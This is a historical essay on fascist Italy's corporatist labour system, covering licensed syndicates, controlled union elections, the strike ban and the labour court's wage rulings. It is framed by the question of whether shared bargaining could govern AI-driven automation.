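# Italian fascist corporatism and bargaining over AI: can labour, capital and the state share decisions about automation?

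## What fascist Italy meant by corporatism

Corporatism organises economic interests into recognised bodies that help make or apply public policy. The idea is older than fascism. Gagliardi (2016), in *The corporatism of Fascist Italy between words and reality*, traces it to the Catholic social thinkers of the 1880s and 1890s, who hoped it would prevent both class war and state interference. Pasetti notes in *The Fascist Labour Charter and its transnational spread* that by the early 1920s nationalists in Portugal and France and guild socialists in Britain had their own versions. Germany and France had set up national economic councils by 1925, but these only gave advice. Mussolini's government went further, writing corporatism into labour law, economic administration and finally parliament between 1926 and 1939.

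Most of the confusion about fascist corporatism comes from the Italian words *sindacato* and *corporazione*. A *sindacato*, or syndicate, was the state-licensed organisation of either the employers or the workers in one trade. A *corporazione*, or corporation, was a state body, not a company, in which the employers' and workers' syndicates of one branch of the economy sat together. The syndicates date from 1926 and the corporations proper from 1934, so the "corporate state" had hardly any corporations for nearly half of its existence.

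Fascist leaders claimed that this machinery ended class conflict by law. It did not bring the social harmony or direct representation they promised. Even Elward (2015), who takes the ideology seriously, concedes this in *Fascist Corporativism and the Myth of the New State*. It remains an open question what the machinery did do, and for whom. The answer bears on whether a free country could use any of it without the dictatorship, for instance to let AI developers, employers, workers and governments decide together how fast machines take over human work.

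### Strikes, squads and the Vidoni pact

Italian industry lost 18.9 million working days to strikes in 1919 and 16.4 million in 1920. Luigi Einaudi, a liberal economist who reported from Turin for The Economist, gave the figures in its article *The Bill on Industrial Disputes* (1926). The loss fell to 7.8 million days in 1921 and 6.3 million in the first ten months of 1922. Mussolini took office at the end of that October, and strikes almost stopped, with only 296,000 days lost in all of 1923. The number rose to 1.16 million in 1924, still about a sixteenth of the 1919 level.

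The strike wave ended before Parliament banned strikes in 1926. Part of the cause lay within the labour movement. According to Schneider's *The Corporative System* (1936), the revolutionary wave collapsed in the autumn of 1920 and left industrial workers badly disorganised. Fascist squads were another major cause.

The Socialist Party won almost three-quarters of the vote in the province of Bologna in 1919. Slate's *This Is the Violence of Which I Approve* (2017) recounts how, between March and May 1921, fascist squads there destroyed dozens of newspaper offices, chambers of labour (the local union headquarters), peasant leagues, cooperatives and social clubs. They beat and threatened socialist officials until they resigned. Fascists then did the same across northern and central Italy.

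In *The fascisti exposed*, Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist deputy whom fascists murdered in 1924, described how fascists took over the district employment bureau at Marmorta, in the Bologna countryside. At the end of October 1922, he wrote, they attacked the bureau, burned its registers, stayed for a week and locked it up. In December the secretary of the local fascist branch took away the tables and cupboards in a lorry. In April 1923 the fascist trade union moved in.

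By 1925 the government backed the fascist unions, but employers could still sign agreements with others, and those in Turin wanted to keep that freedom. When the fascists demanded a bargaining monopoly, the metal employers' association, whose spokesmen included Agnelli of Fiat, replied that existing agreements were still in force. *La società industriale nel ventennio fascista* describes how the fascists then turned to reprisals. With the full support of Mussolini and the party, they intimidated many factory committees, which represented workers inside each plant, into resigning.

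Confindustria, the confederation of industrial employers, and the fascist union confederation signed the pact at Palazzo Vidoni in Rome on 2 October 1925. Under its terms, all contracts had to be made between organisations belonging to the two confederations, and the factory committees were to be abolished. This rid employers of troublesome committees on the shop floor, where socialists had been strong, but they could no longer choose whom to bargain with. Some Turin firms still made company agreements with their own workers' representatives into early 1926. The free unions could not work around the pact in this way, and the General Confederation of Labour and its Catholic counterpart dissolved themselves in January 1927.

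### Rossoni, Rocco and the law of April 1926

The Vidoni pact settled who would represent industrial workers, but fascists still disagreed about what kind of organisation those workers should belong to.

Edmondo Rossoni, who led the fascist unions, wanted employers and workers in the same organisation. He had started as a revolutionary syndicalist, who believed that unions would bring about revolution, and had become a nationalist while organising Italian emigrants in North America. In farming he had some success with "mixed" syndicates of small proprietors and peasants. Industrialists refused to join mixed bodies, and their confederation, Confindustria, insisted on separate organisations. Landowners who had backed Rossoni against the socialist leagues grew suspicious once they saw, in Schneider's words, "the old labor tactics creeping in under new colors". A mixed body under a union leader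 would have given that leader a say over employers as well as workers, and the employers had no need to accept it.

Alfredo Rocco, the Minister of Justice, came from the conservative Nationalist Association, which agreed to merge with the Fascist Party in 1923. He did not think the classes were naturally in harmony. Williamson, in *Corporatism and Fascist Italy (1922-39)*, describes a doctrine under which the state would impose order on conflicting interests and justify this by pointing to an outside threat, Italy's dependence on an international economy controlled by foreigners. Rocco therefore accepted separate organisations for employers and workers, provided the state had authority over both. Gagliardi sees this as new because Rocco accepted that classes existed and needed organisations, but turned private interest groups into public institutions whose authority came more from state recognition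 than from their members.

The law of 3 April 1926, which Rocco drafted, kept employers and workers in separate associations, as Confindustria wanted. The government recognised one association of each kind in every trade, and in practice only fascist unions won recognition on the workers' side. Contracts between the recognised associations bound everyone in the trade. Special courts settled disputes that negotiation could not, and strikes and lockouts became offences. A decree of 1 July added a Ministry of Corporations, which Mussolini headed himself.

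Rossoni still had a single confederation covering all the organised workers. The law allowed one such body on each side, and he hoped employers would form theirs so that he could keep his. But employers in industry and agriculture were too used to their independence to merge, and in 1928 he had to split his confederation into several to match theirs.

He also pressed for a code of labour law, but got the Charter of Labour instead, which the Grand Council of Fascism, the regime's highest party body, issued on 21 April 1927. Rossoni's draft had included a minimum wage and an eight-hour day. The Grand Council replaced both with the general principle that wages should follow the cost of living, the state of production and the output of labour. The Charter's thirty articles were more specific about night work, the weekly rest day, paid holidays, dismissal and insurance.

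The first article of the Labour Charter defined the nation as "a moral, political and economic unity, realized wholly in the fascist state". Other articles left employers in charge of their firms and called private initiative the most useful means of production. The state was to step in only where private initiative was missing or inadequate, or where the public interest required it. Pasetti stresses that the Charter had no legal force. A correspondent in The Economist's *Italy's Labour Charter* (1927) thought that publication in the official gazette at least bound the government to bring in laws to match.

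One provision required employers to hire through public labour exchanges and give preference to members of the Fascist Party or the fascist syndicates. Rigola, a veteran of the old General Confederation of Labour, objected that in times of unemployment this meant starvation for socialists, Catholics and liberals.

### Bottai, Spirito and the late arrival of the corporations

So far the system dealt almost entirely with labour relations. Mussolini was in no hurry to extend it, and told the Grand Council that he would create corporations only where there was a definite call for them.

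Giuseppe Bottai, who did much to build the ministry between 1926 and 1932, wanted a corporatism as totalitarian as Rocco's but based on participation. Producers would govern the economy through their own corporations, and their support would sustain the regime. In 1930 the government opened the National Council of Corporations, an assembly of about 150 syndicate representatives, experts and politicians. By then fascist propaganda had advertised the corporate state so widely that having no corporations was awkward. According to Williamson, the Council's seven sections therefore doubled as "expedient corporations".

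The philosopher Ugo Spirito took the idea furthest, at a congress in Ferrara in May 1932. Under his "proprietary corporation", a company would become a public institution and own its means of production. Control would pass from shareholders to everyone who worked there, each holding a part according to rank, and outside capital would keep only a passive share in profits. Spirito later described the proposal as communist in character. Some on the fascist left disliked it because unions would have little purpose in a firm that belonged to its workers. The regime enacted nothing like it until February 1944, when Mussolini's rump republic in the German-occupied north decreed management boards of managers, technicians and workers. The decree had little effect because of the war and occupation.

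The depression led the government to create the corporations. Banks and industrial firms kept asking it for subsidies, tariffs and rescue, and in 1934 Mussolini complained that three-quarters of the nation's business depended on the state. A law of 5 February 1934 provided for the new bodies, and in May he announced twenty-two of them. Most covered successive stages of making a product. One, for example, covered both sugar beet and sugar refining.

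The law followed Rocco's project rather than the other three. Gagliardi finds that the act of 1926 carried it out in full. Elward argues, against most earlier historians, that the regime also meant to weaken big business over time, but still traces the design mainly to Rocco and Mussolini. The syndicalists' wishes survived largely in the way propaganda portrayed the system.

People have long disagreed over whether fascist corporatism was a sham. Antifascist writers of the 1930s, including Gaetano Salvemini, dismissed it as a swindle or a bluff. They were right about the promised self-government of producers, but Rocco did achieve what he had promised, which was to subject organised labour to the state.

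### How the bodies fitted together

The table gives the arrangement after the reform of 1934, as Schneider described it.

| Body | Who belonged to it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Syndicate | Employers or workers of one trade | Represented that side of the trade |
| Federation | Related syndicates on the same side | Negotiated most labour contracts, through provincial branches |
| Confederation (nine) | All the federations of one side in a whole sector, such as industry | Dealt with wages, unemployment and insurance; chose members of the corporations |
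| Corporation (twenty-two) | Both sides of one branch, with experts and party members | Took up the economic problems of that branch |
| National Council of Corporations | The 823 members of the corporations' councils | Formal ratification |
| Central Corporative Committee | Ministers, party secretaries, heads of the confederations | Final decisions |
| Ministry of Corporations | Officials under Mussolini as minister | Licensed syndicates, ratified contracts, arbitrated, presided over the joint bodies |

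Employers and workers were organised in separate, parallel hierarchies. In textiles, for example, a mill worker came under a workers' syndicate, which belonged to a federation, which belonged to the confederation of industrial workers. Mill owners had the same three levels on the employers' side. The provincial branches of the two federations negotiated wage contracts, which the ministry ratified. If the confederations could not agree on a wage question, the ministry arbitrated.

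Questions about the textile trade as a whole went to the textile corporation. Its council of fifty-eight had twenty-four members from the employers, twenty-four from the workers and ten others, including three from the Fascist Party. When employers and workers split evenly, those ten decided the vote. Mussolini presided over every council as Minister of Corporations, and as head of government he had to confirm each member.

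In theory, local syndicates were the basis of the system. In February 1934, however, Mussolini told the Chamber of Deputies that they had withered while the federations and confederations above them had grown strong and bureaucratic. He promised that the new law would correct this, but the same reform restricted legal recognition to national organisations, so hundreds of provincial bodies became branches of national federations and depended on them for money. Excluding the small syndicates of the professions, 172 associations still had the power to negotiate contracts.

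Theorists had hoped that the National Council, with its 823 members, would grow into a corporative parliament. On 18 April 1935 a decree gave full powers over corporative matters to the Central Corporative Committee and left the Council to ratify the Committee's work later. The Committee included most of the cabinet and the heads of the party. Workers' and employers' confederations also had seats, but their presidents needed the government's approval to hold office.

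### The Chamber of 1939 and the end of the system

Einaudi had expected the recognised associations to become the main source of political power "before long", but they waited thirteen years for a chamber of their own. Although they helped choose parliamentary candidates from 1928, the Chamber of Deputies survived until December 1938. The Grand Council had approved the plan to replace it that October. Mussolini sent over the bills on 29 November, according to the record of the Camera dei deputati.

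Gianfrancesco (2008), in *Parlamento e regolamenti parlamentari in epoca fascista*, reconstructs the last sitting, on 14 December. The deputies first voted unanimously, by acclamation, to convert five decrees on race and on discrimination against Jewish citizens into law. They then approved, also by acclamation, the bill abolishing their own chamber. The Chamber of Fasces and Corporations, which combined party officials with members of the corporations, opened on 23 March 1939 with 682 unelected "national councillors".

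The Chamber of Fasces and Corporations lasted a little over four years. Mussolini fell on 25 July 1943, and on 2 August the new government issued decree-laws suppressing the Fascist Party and dissolving the Chamber. The Gazzetta Ufficiale (1943) printed them three days later. The same issue carries a notice from the Ministry of Corporations, which was still operating, about the defacing of identification marks for precious metals.

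## One licensed organisation for each side

Exclusive representation is the legal right of one organisation to speak for everyone in a trade, including non-members. The law of April 1926 offered this right to workers' and employers' organisations on almost identical terms. Field (1938) set out those terms in detail in *The Syndical and Corporative Institutions of Italian Fascism* and asked syndicate officials how they applied them.

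### Conditions for a licence

A workers' syndicate had to enrol at least a tenth of the workers in its trade and district. An employers' syndicate had to enrol firms that employed at least a tenth of them, so a few large companies could meet the threshold alone. Both had to provide welfare, training and "moral and national" education, and their officers had to show competence, good morals and "sure national faith". The government decided who met the test of national faith, so it could reject any union leader it disliked.

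A syndicate gained recognition by royal decree, on the proposal of the Ministers of Corporations and of the Interior. The decree also approved its by-laws, which the government could later rewrite on its own authority. If the government withdrew recognition, which it could do for "serious causes", the syndicate ceased to exist and a state trustee liquidated its property.

Other unions remained legal on paper, to protect the fascist unions' place at the International Labour Organisation. But these other unions could not make binding contracts or call strikes, and the police watched them. Nobody could belong to both one of them and a recognised syndicate.

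A recognised syndicate could charge annual dues to everyone it represented, up to one day's pay for a worker and one day's payroll for an employer. Employers deducted workers' dues from wages. Each syndicate posted a list of local payers for a month, and anyone who objected to being on it had to appeal to the Minister of Corporations. A tenth of the money went to a state fund that covered some of the ministry's expenses. The dues also funded training, welfare and official bodies such as the fascist youth organisation and the Dopolavoro, which ran workers' leisure activities.

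Only members of a syndicate could take part in its elections, and they had to be "of good moral and political character from the national point of view". At the end of 1934 the workers' syndicates represented 7.15 million people, of whom 4.61 million were members. The other two and a half million were liable for dues but had no part in choosing the leaders.

### Elections that needed approval

Members had little choice either. Under the by-laws of 1934, someone higher up had to approve each elected leader.

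| Office | Who voted | Who had to approve the result |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a communal syndicate | Its members | Head of the provincial syndicate |
| Head of a provincial syndicate | Communal heads, and members without one | Head of the national federation |
| Head of a national federation | Mainly provincial heads | Ministry of Corporations |
| President of a confederation | Its council, including the federation heads, which could only nominate | The government, which made the appointment |

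This arrangement let leaders influence who would vote on their re-election. A provincial secretary, for example, approved the communal heads who would later vote on whether to keep him. The head of the federation likewise approved the provincial secretaries who would vote on whether to keep him.

An official of one workers' confederation openly described a local election to Field. The confederation sent someone to hold the meeting and suggest a candidate, whom members usually elected without question. "There may sometimes be some boos and groans," he said, and then "we talk it over with them". Field also read two years of meeting reports in *Il Lavoro Fascista*, the unions' daily paper, and found almost no contested elections.

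Once in office, leaders rarely had to answer to their members. A federation's assembly normally met once every three years. A provincial assembly could meet only if its own secretary called it, and the secretary needed permission from the head of the federation. Leaders negotiated wage contracts with no duty to consult the workers those contracts would cover.

Their superiors, however, could remove them for being "in any way unsuitable for the office held". The government could also replace a syndicate's leaders with a commissioner, and often did. From January to September 1934, while the government prepared the reorganisation of the syndicates, commissioners ran all thirteen existing confederations. Six of the commissioners stayed on as presidents.

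### Why equal rules gave unequal voice

The government had the same legal powers over employers. But in 1926 it recognised employers' existing main trade associations, whereas fascist unions replaced the ones workers had built. Williamson finds that Confindustria's leadership stayed largely the same after the law, though the associations went through internal purges and the people who rose were those willing to deal with the regime.

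*La società industriale nel ventennio fascista* shows the limits of this continuity in Turin. The president and vice-president of the city's industrial league resigned within days of the law. Gino Olivetti, the secretary of Confindustria, accepted the new order and stayed until the end of 1933, when the presidents of all the employers' confederations had to resign. Confindustria now chose the heads of the Turin associations from lists of three names put forward by their boards. The industrialists had lost some independence, but they kept their own organisation, with economic power behind it.

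Confindustria and its federations also kept outsiders away by limiting elected office to owners, managers and directors of member firms, who could not draw a salary for it. A party man looking for a paid post therefore had little to gain there. Other federations often accepted anyone "who in any way is the expression" of the trade, a phrase loose enough to admit someone who had never worked in it. Employees with some managerial authority belonged to separate syndicates on the employers' side, so the workers' syndicates could not draw on these employees' knowledge of running the firm.

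Both sides hired their office staff through personal connections and from much the same group, young middle-class people who usually had a university education. This did less harm to employers, because their elected officers knew the business and could supervise the staff. The workers' local officers generally came from the trade, but they kept their ordinary jobs. Field thought they had time for little more than reading and accepting documents that the paid staff had drawn up.

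At higher levels, the workers' leaders more often came from outside the trades they represented. In 1934 this was true of all the presidents of the commercial workers' federations, although officials said that many presidents of the industrial workers' federations came from their own trades. The president of the farm workers' confederation had earlier sat on the directing committee of the farm employers' confederation.

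The corporations of 1934 gave most employers and workers equal numbers of seats, but the workers' nominees were screened in several stages. According to the official Field interviewed, each workers' federation first elected its own list. Officials of the confederation then usually persuaded it to replace some current members of the trade with prominent people who had once had some connection to it. The ministry made more changes of the same kind and, after consulting the party, struck out anyone the party considered "unreliable". Field did not describe how the employers' lists were drawn up or how much interference they faced.

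Mussolini chose each corporation's vice-president from its three Fascist Party members, and the vice-president usually chaired the meetings after the first day. Field traced the careers of twenty of the twenty-two vice-presidents. Ten had been employers, three had been officers of workers' syndicates, six had combined a profession with party posts, and one seemed to have worked only for the party. The meetings were therefore not neutral, even with equal seats for each side, because the chair was far more likely to be a former employer than a former syndicate officer.

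### The split of 1928

Until November 1928 the workers had one advantage over the employers, a single confederation led by Rossoni. The government then replaced it with six: one each for industry, agriculture and commerce, one for banking and insurance together, and one for each of the two branches of transport. The employers already had six, because the other trade associations had feared that industrialists would dominate a joint confederation.

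Field suspected that the government acted because Rossoni was becoming too powerful. Musso reads the split the same way in *Lavoro e sindacato nell'economia fascista*. It broke up the largest mass organisation in fascism and removed a centre of power whose leader might have overshadowed Mussolini.

The split hurt workers more than a similar one would have hurt employers. Unions could not strike, so their only real source of pressure was the regime's need for popular support. A leader who spoke for workers in every sector could use that pressure far better than six presidents who each spoke for a single sector.

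### Shut out of the factory

Workers' representatives inside the plant would have mattered at least as much as leaders in Rome. Mioni's *The "Two-Faced Janus" of Social Collaboration* traces the factory committees, also called shop committees, to company agreements from 1906. The fascists lacked the support to win elections to them. In Turin's factory elections of early 1924, the free metalworkers' union won 81 per cent of the vote and the fascist unions about 15 per cent, according to the Fondazione Di Vittorio's *Relazione Palaia*.

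In February 1923 the fascist unions proposed replacing the committees with *fiduciari*, trusted workers whom the union would appoint to represent it in each plant. The Turin industrialists agreed on condition that the workers elect the *fiduciari*. The fascists had so little support that this condition amounted to a refusal.

The Vidoni pact abolished the factory committees and left the question of *fiduciari* (union delegates in the factory) for future talks. Five days later, Mussolini's office settled it by announcing that a factory could have only one hierarchy, the technical one. The committees' functions passed to the provincial syndicate, which could raise a grievance with the employers' association but not with the firm.

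The unions tried again in 1929, when the first national contract for the metal industry came into effect and they needed people in the plants to check that firms kept to it. Malusardi, who led the fascist union in Turin, renamed the *fiduciari* "company correspondents" to avoid sounding communist, and assured employers that the correspondents would have no power to negotiate. He still had trouble finding workers willing to take the job, because they feared dismissal. In September a national committee of the syndicates rejected the *fiduciari* in principle and in practice, on a motion from the party secretary, Augusto Turati, and Bottai of the Ministry of Corporations.

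The union still had sympathisers in some plants who could pass on complaints, but they had no official standing. The union could generally act only when a worker came forward. Some employers dealt with their workforce directly through company welfare schemes. One company's leisure club had its own "fiduciari", chosen by foremen and office heads, who reported on what their workmates needed.

The regime granted *fiduciari*, or factory representatives, in October 1939, fourteen years after the Vidoni pact. Musso argues that by then the regime had long experience of controlling the unions from above, employers had less to fear, and the approach of war had made workers' support more valuable. But wartime discipline soon took over in the factories, and the new representatives achieved little.

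### How much bargaining took place

Field concluded that the syndicates were mainly organs of the government, under the dictatorship of the party, though employers felt this control less because they were closer to the people in power. The Fondazione Di Vittorio likewise describes a union subordinate to both employers and the state. Much of the evidence on appointments supports both accounts.

Musso thinks union officials were more than a "transmission belt" for party orders. The union was also a bureaucracy whose officials wanted a larger share of power within the regime, and they could press their claims only if they expressed at least some of what workers wanted. This gave them a reason to resist employers, even though workers had not chosen them.

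Such resistance was common during the depression. Between 1930 and 1934, individual firms repeatedly asked for wage cuts, saying they had to compete abroad. The provincial syndicate mostly refused, as did the national organisation, and the request then went to the ministry. The union's newspaper claimed that firms asked for cuts of 25 to 30 per cent and got 2 or 3, though the union agreed to a 10 per cent cut at Fiat in 1932. Still, employers complained that the union was too reluctant to give way, which suggests that it did not simply obey them.

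In Turin the union also checked piece-rate earnings and the grades in which firms placed their workers. The metal industry there had 1,380 disputes in 1932, most of them about individuals. *La società industriale nel ventennio fascista* argues that this work went beyond conciliation, because disputes over the meaning of a contract could affect later contracts. Local activists could raise shop-floor problems in the metalworkers' paper, *Il Maglio*.

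An internal document from Turin shows how weak the fascist union's position was. In it, the union compared its results with those of the free unions, which it called "subversive organisations". Between the second quarter of 1924 and August 1925, employers had granted the free unions 20 centesimi for every point by which the cost of living rose. On the same scale, the following year should have brought a rise of 2.40 lire, but the fascist union got 40 centesimi.

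Local officials did bargain, mostly to limit losses and enforce terms agreed elsewhere. Musso himself says the protections of the late 1930s were advanced on paper but had little success in practice. He also warns against treating membership figures as a sign of support. Workers called the union card a "bread card" because the union helped run job placement and assisted people in need.

### If members could choose their leaders

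Some of the rules would help workers if members could elect and remove the leaders and the ministry lost its veto. Compulsory dues would give their union a secure income, and exclusive representation would stop employers from looking for a more compliant union to sign with.

Even an honest vote could leave out most of the trade, because a syndicate could win its licence with a tenth of the workforce and turn away people whose politics it disliked. To prevent this, everyone the syndicate represented would need a vote. According to a bill in the Italian Parliament, Article 39 of the postwar republican constitution made democratic internal rules a condition for registering a union. The article kept contracts that bound a whole trade, but several unions would negotiate them together, with weight in proportion to their membership, though no law put this system into effect.

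Employers would also keep the advantage of small numbers. Field noted that many of them knew one another and could agree on a common position without formal meetings. Workers in a large trade needed assemblies to do the same, and the by-laws made these rare and hard to call. The law banned both strikes and lockouts, but employers needed the lockout much less than workers needed the strike, so the ban would weaken even popular workers' leaders.

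Keeping unions out of the factory would probably favour employers most. A firm knew what it paid each worker and how it set piece rates. An elected union leader outside the gates would still depend on workers willing to risk their jobs by complaining. In September 1943, less than two months after Mussolini's fall, the free unions and employers agreed to bring back the shop committees.

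## Binding contracts, the strike ban and the labour court

The law of April 1926 made binding contracts, the strike ban and the labour court depend on one another. Without the right to strike, workers needed another way to break a deadlock, and the court was meant to provide one. A court award would have been little use if firms outside the syndicate could ignore it, so awards bound those firms too.

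### Contracts for a whole trade

Binding extension is the rule that a collective agreement applies to all firms and workers in a trade, including those who did not sign. In the Italian procedure Field describes, the heads of the two recognised associations signed a written, fixed-term contract and deposited it with the Ministry of Corporations, or with the prefect if it covered a single province. Inspectors checked that the contract complied with the law. Once the authorities had published it, it applied to the whole trade unless the text named a smaller group. From January 1934, a contract stayed in force after its term ended until a new contract or a court award replaced it.

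The collective contract replaced any individually agreed terms that were worse for the worker, but he kept any that were better. Every contract also had to cover certain subjects from the Charter of Labour, such as discipline and the trial period.

Some contract terms were substantial on paper. A 1935 contract covered "assistants" in cotton mills, who adjusted the machines and monitored the other workers' progress. It gave them an eight-hour day and six days' paid holiday a year, rising to ten after five years with the same firm. A sick assistant kept his job for six months and drew two-thirds of his pay for the first three. Dismissal required 28 days' notice and eight days' pay for each year of service since 1919. But the eight hours excluded up to forty minutes a day of preparation, for which the firm paid nothing extra. A local contract for pastry shops in Rome set women's wages 20 per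 cent below the listed rates.

By the end of 1935 the syndicates had deposited 1,092 contracts covering more than one province and 14,534 local ones. The authorities had published 785 of the multi-province contracts and 9,164 of the local ones, so more than a third of all contracts had not come into force.

Making contracts binding on the whole trade helped employers who paid the agreed wage, because competitors could not legally undercut them by paying less. It also protected workers who had never joined the syndicate. But when the syndicate's officials accepted a wage cut, they lowered the legal minimum wage for every worker in the trade.

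### The ban on strikes and lockouts

The government's original bill made arbitration compulsory only in agriculture and public services. The Economist reported that fascist union leaders and farming representatives wanted industry included, and that the industrialists gave way after Mussolini spoke. Parliament then banned strikes and lockouts throughout the economy.

According to *La réforme syndicale en Italie* (1926), a French edition of the law and its parliamentary papers, employers who locked out their workers risked a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 lire. The penalty applied if they suspended work "without justified reasons" and only to change their employees' conditions. An employer who could show another reason for closing, such as a lack of orders, was therefore much safer. Williamson thinks the rule was easy to get round.

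Strikers risked fines of 100 to 1,000 lire each. For a rice-field worker on 17 lire a day in 1927, that was six to fifty-nine days' pay. Penalties were heavier for leaders, for strikes in public services and for strikes that led to demonstrations or riots. Leaders could also face the Special Tribunal for the Defence of the State.

Some workers went on strike anyway. From 1926 to October 1933, the courts convicted 7,750 people over 153 strikes, according to Ministry of Justice figures in Field. Of these strikes, 120 concerned contracts and 32 aimed to pressure the authorities. In 1934 the courts convicted another 281 workers over twelve strikes. The figures cover only strikes that ended in a conviction, so the true number of strikes may have been higher.

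Over the same years the courts convicted employers of only three lockouts. In one, five butchers had closed their shops in 1934 to get the legal price of meat raised.

### Three judges and two experts

The labour court was a special section of each of Italy's sixteen courts of appeal. Three judges sat with two citizens who were "experts in the problems of production and of labor". The president of the court of appeal chose the experts from a list. With some exceptions they needed a university degree, which must have kept most workers off the bench.

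The court applied the ordinary rules for interpreting contracts when a dispute concerned the meaning of an existing one. When it set new terms, Article 16 of the law required it to decide by "equity" and to reconcile the interests of employers and workers while always protecting the "superior interests of production".

The ministry's report on the bill explained this last phrase. According to *La réforme syndicale en Italie*, society had an interest in firms producing goods, and doing so cheaply enough to compete with foreign producers. A public prosecutor therefore had to take part in each case to represent the general interest.

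Industrialists feared that the labour court's judges would give in to pressure from workers and grant ruinous wages. The Senate committee on the bill assured them, in a report reprinted in *La réforme syndicale en Italie*, that the rule about production guaranteed that judges could never award more than the industry could afford. Some workers' groups argued from the same rule that the court would usually cut wages, because it could not force owners to invest without a profit. The committee replied that any such cut would only reflect economic laws.

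This reply conceded much of the workers' point. The law capped wages at what the industry could bear but set no equally firm minimum. The Charter of Labour later referred to the cost of living, but that did not create a firm minimum, because the Charter was not law.

The committee also suggested that a judge could set a wage by comparing economic conditions when the old wage was set with current ones, taking account of selling prices, costs and above all the cost-of-living index. *La réforme syndicale en Italie* calls this a judgement "of difference". The method was practical because a judge did not need a theory of the just wage to use it. But using it meant accepting the old wage as a fair starting point, so any workers whose wages had fallen behind while fascists were destroying the free unions would not recover what they had lost.

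Judges also had few ways to check what employers told them about costs. They could look up the cost of living in official statistics, but for production costs, as Field read the law, they had to rely on oral testimony and whatever documents the parties chose to submit. Employers therefore controlled most of the evidence for their main argument, that they could not afford to pay more.

The Senate committee also considered the argument that strikes, by raising wages, forced owners to improve their production methods. It accepted that this might be partly true, but thought that technical improvement soon reached a limit. It added that the court could apply the same pressure by stopping employers from keeping wages too low.

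### Conciliation before a hearing

Only a recognised syndicate could bring a collective dispute to court, or the public prosecutor if the public interest required it. Before a case could be heard, it had to pass through several attempts at a settlement:

1. The federation or confederation above the syndicate had to try to settle the dispute.
2. If a corporation linked the two sides, it had to try as well.
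3. If these attempts failed, the syndicate could sue, but the president of the court then had to make an attempt of his own.
4. If he also failed, the court heard the case, including the prosecutor's conclusions, and gave its award.

An award had the same force as a collective contract and bound the whole trade. The losing side could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, but only on points of law.

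Williamson attributes this long chain partly to employers' worries about what judges might award. The Ministry of Corporations often mediated or arbitrated too, although the law did not require this before a case went to court. Officials so had several chances to settle a dispute before a judge ruled on it.

Either side could ask the court to revise a signed contract before it expired if they could show "a notable change in the state of facts". When prices were falling, this mostly helped employers, who could point to their shrinking income.

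### The rice-hoers' case

The first case to reach the labour court concerned the rice-hoers of the Po valley, whose seasonal work was painful and unhealthy. In March 1927 their syndicate agreed to a 10 per cent wage cut, which left them with 17 to 19 lire a day. A few days later the employers argued that the price of rice was still falling and demanded 14 lire for everyone, about 30 per cent below the previous year's wages. The syndicate refused, and the ministry failed to get the two sides to agree. In June the employers took the dispute to the Court of Appeal in Rome.

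There they asked for a 20 per cent cut in the rates in the March contract. The workers' syndicate offered a cut of 0.60 lire a day. The public prosecutor accepted that rice had lost value but did not want wages to fall too far. The court awarded the cut the syndicate had offered.

| Stage | Lowest daily wage (lire) | Highest daily wage (lire) |
|---|---|---|
| 1926, worked out from the 10 per cent cut | 18.90 | 21.10 |
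| Contract of March 1927 | 17.00 | 19.00 |
| Employers' demand after the contract | 14.00 | 14.00 |
| Employers' request in court | 13.60 | 15.20 |
| Workers' syndicate's offer | 16.40 | 18.40 |
| Court's award | 16.40 | 18.40 |

The employers went back on the contract within days of signing it and asked the court for a further wage cut. The court granted less than a fifth of what they asked for, but they gave up nothing in return. Together, the contract and the award cut the lowest wage by about 13 per cent.

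### The seamen's case

In June 1927 the seamen's syndicate signed a contract that lowered wages considerably. In December the shipowners asked for further cuts. The workers' representatives refused, and neither the Minister of Communications nor the Minister of Corporations could get the two sides to agree, so this case also went to the court in Rome.

The owners wanted to cut the pay of freighter crews by 20 to 28 per cent. The workers' representatives now offered cuts of their own:

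- 5 per cent for all sailors, and a further 15 lire a month for those on passenger ships
- 3 per cent for officers on freighters
- 8 per cent for officers and salaried staff on passenger ships who had no dependants

The public prosecutor opposed any further reduction. The court left wages unchanged for the first half of 1928, except that the lower ranks on freighters lost 15 lire a month.

The seamen's representatives had therefore offered to give up more than either the prosecutor or the judges thought right. An independent union would hardly have done this, since it would have had every reason to open by asking for no cut, particularly after the concessions of June. Field took both cases as signs of an "unaggressive attitude" among the workers' officials, who owed their posts to approval from above.

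### How a strike ban changes a bargain

A ban on strikes can lower wages even if the workers would never have gone on strike, because it can weaken their fallback, which is what they get if talks fail. The better a side's fallback, the more it can demand, because it has less to lose by walking away.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement between an employer and his workers is worth 100 units in total. If talks fail, there is a strike, and each side ends up with 20. An agreement therefore adds 60 units. If the two sides split this gain equally, each gets 50, its fallback of 20 plus 30.

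Now suppose the state bans strikes. If talks fail, the workers must keep working under poor conditions set by the employer, so their fallback drops to 10. The employer's rises to 60, because production continues. An agreement now adds only 30 units, or 15 for each side. The workers end up with 25 and the employer with 75.

With an equal split of the gain, the general formula is:

workers' share = (100 + workers' fallback − employer's fallback) ÷ 2

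In this example, the workers lose 25 units. They lose 5 because their own fallback gets worse and 20 because the employer's improves, now that the employer no longer has to fear a stoppage. The matching ban on lockouts did little to offset this, since employers seldom needed them.

A labour court can change the result, because the award both sides expect from it becomes the new fallback. If both sides expected the judges to give the workers 50, the workers' leaders would have no reason to settle for 25. This works only if the judges are independent and the workers' leaders are willing to go to court. Australia, for example, combined compulsory arbitration with independent unions. In Italy the government controlled who led the workers' syndicates, and Williamson finds that the court had no political independence either.

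People friendly to employers or the regime also noticed how weak the workers' position was. An employer who held office in an employers' syndicate told Field privately that labour owed its gains under fascism to the dictatorship's political good sense, and hardly at all to the workers' syndicates. Paul Einzig, whose 1933 book on the fascist economy was clearly favourable, wrote that it was easier in Italy than in any other country to get employees to consent to a wage cut.

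### Why so few disputes reached the court

By 1937 the syndicates had taken only 41 collective disputes to the labour court, and the court had decided 16 of them, according to Williamson. Most of the others ended in a settlement during the proceedings. No dispute involving shop and other commercial workers reached the court between 1929 and 1932.

The regime took the small number of lawsuits as a sign of harmony. A 1933 pamphlet from the Ministry of Corporations credited the "spirit of collaboration" that the syndicates and corporations had fostered. A system that works well can have few lawsuits, since people who can predict a court's decision often settle without it. But there would also be few if the workers' officials gave way early, and the number of cases cannot show which explanation is right.

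The strike figures are more useful here because they reflect what workers did without their officials. Strikers had no organisation behind them and knew they were breaking the law, yet 122 strikes ended in convictions from 1928 to 1931, as the depression took hold. These strikes suggest that harmony did not reach the shop floor.

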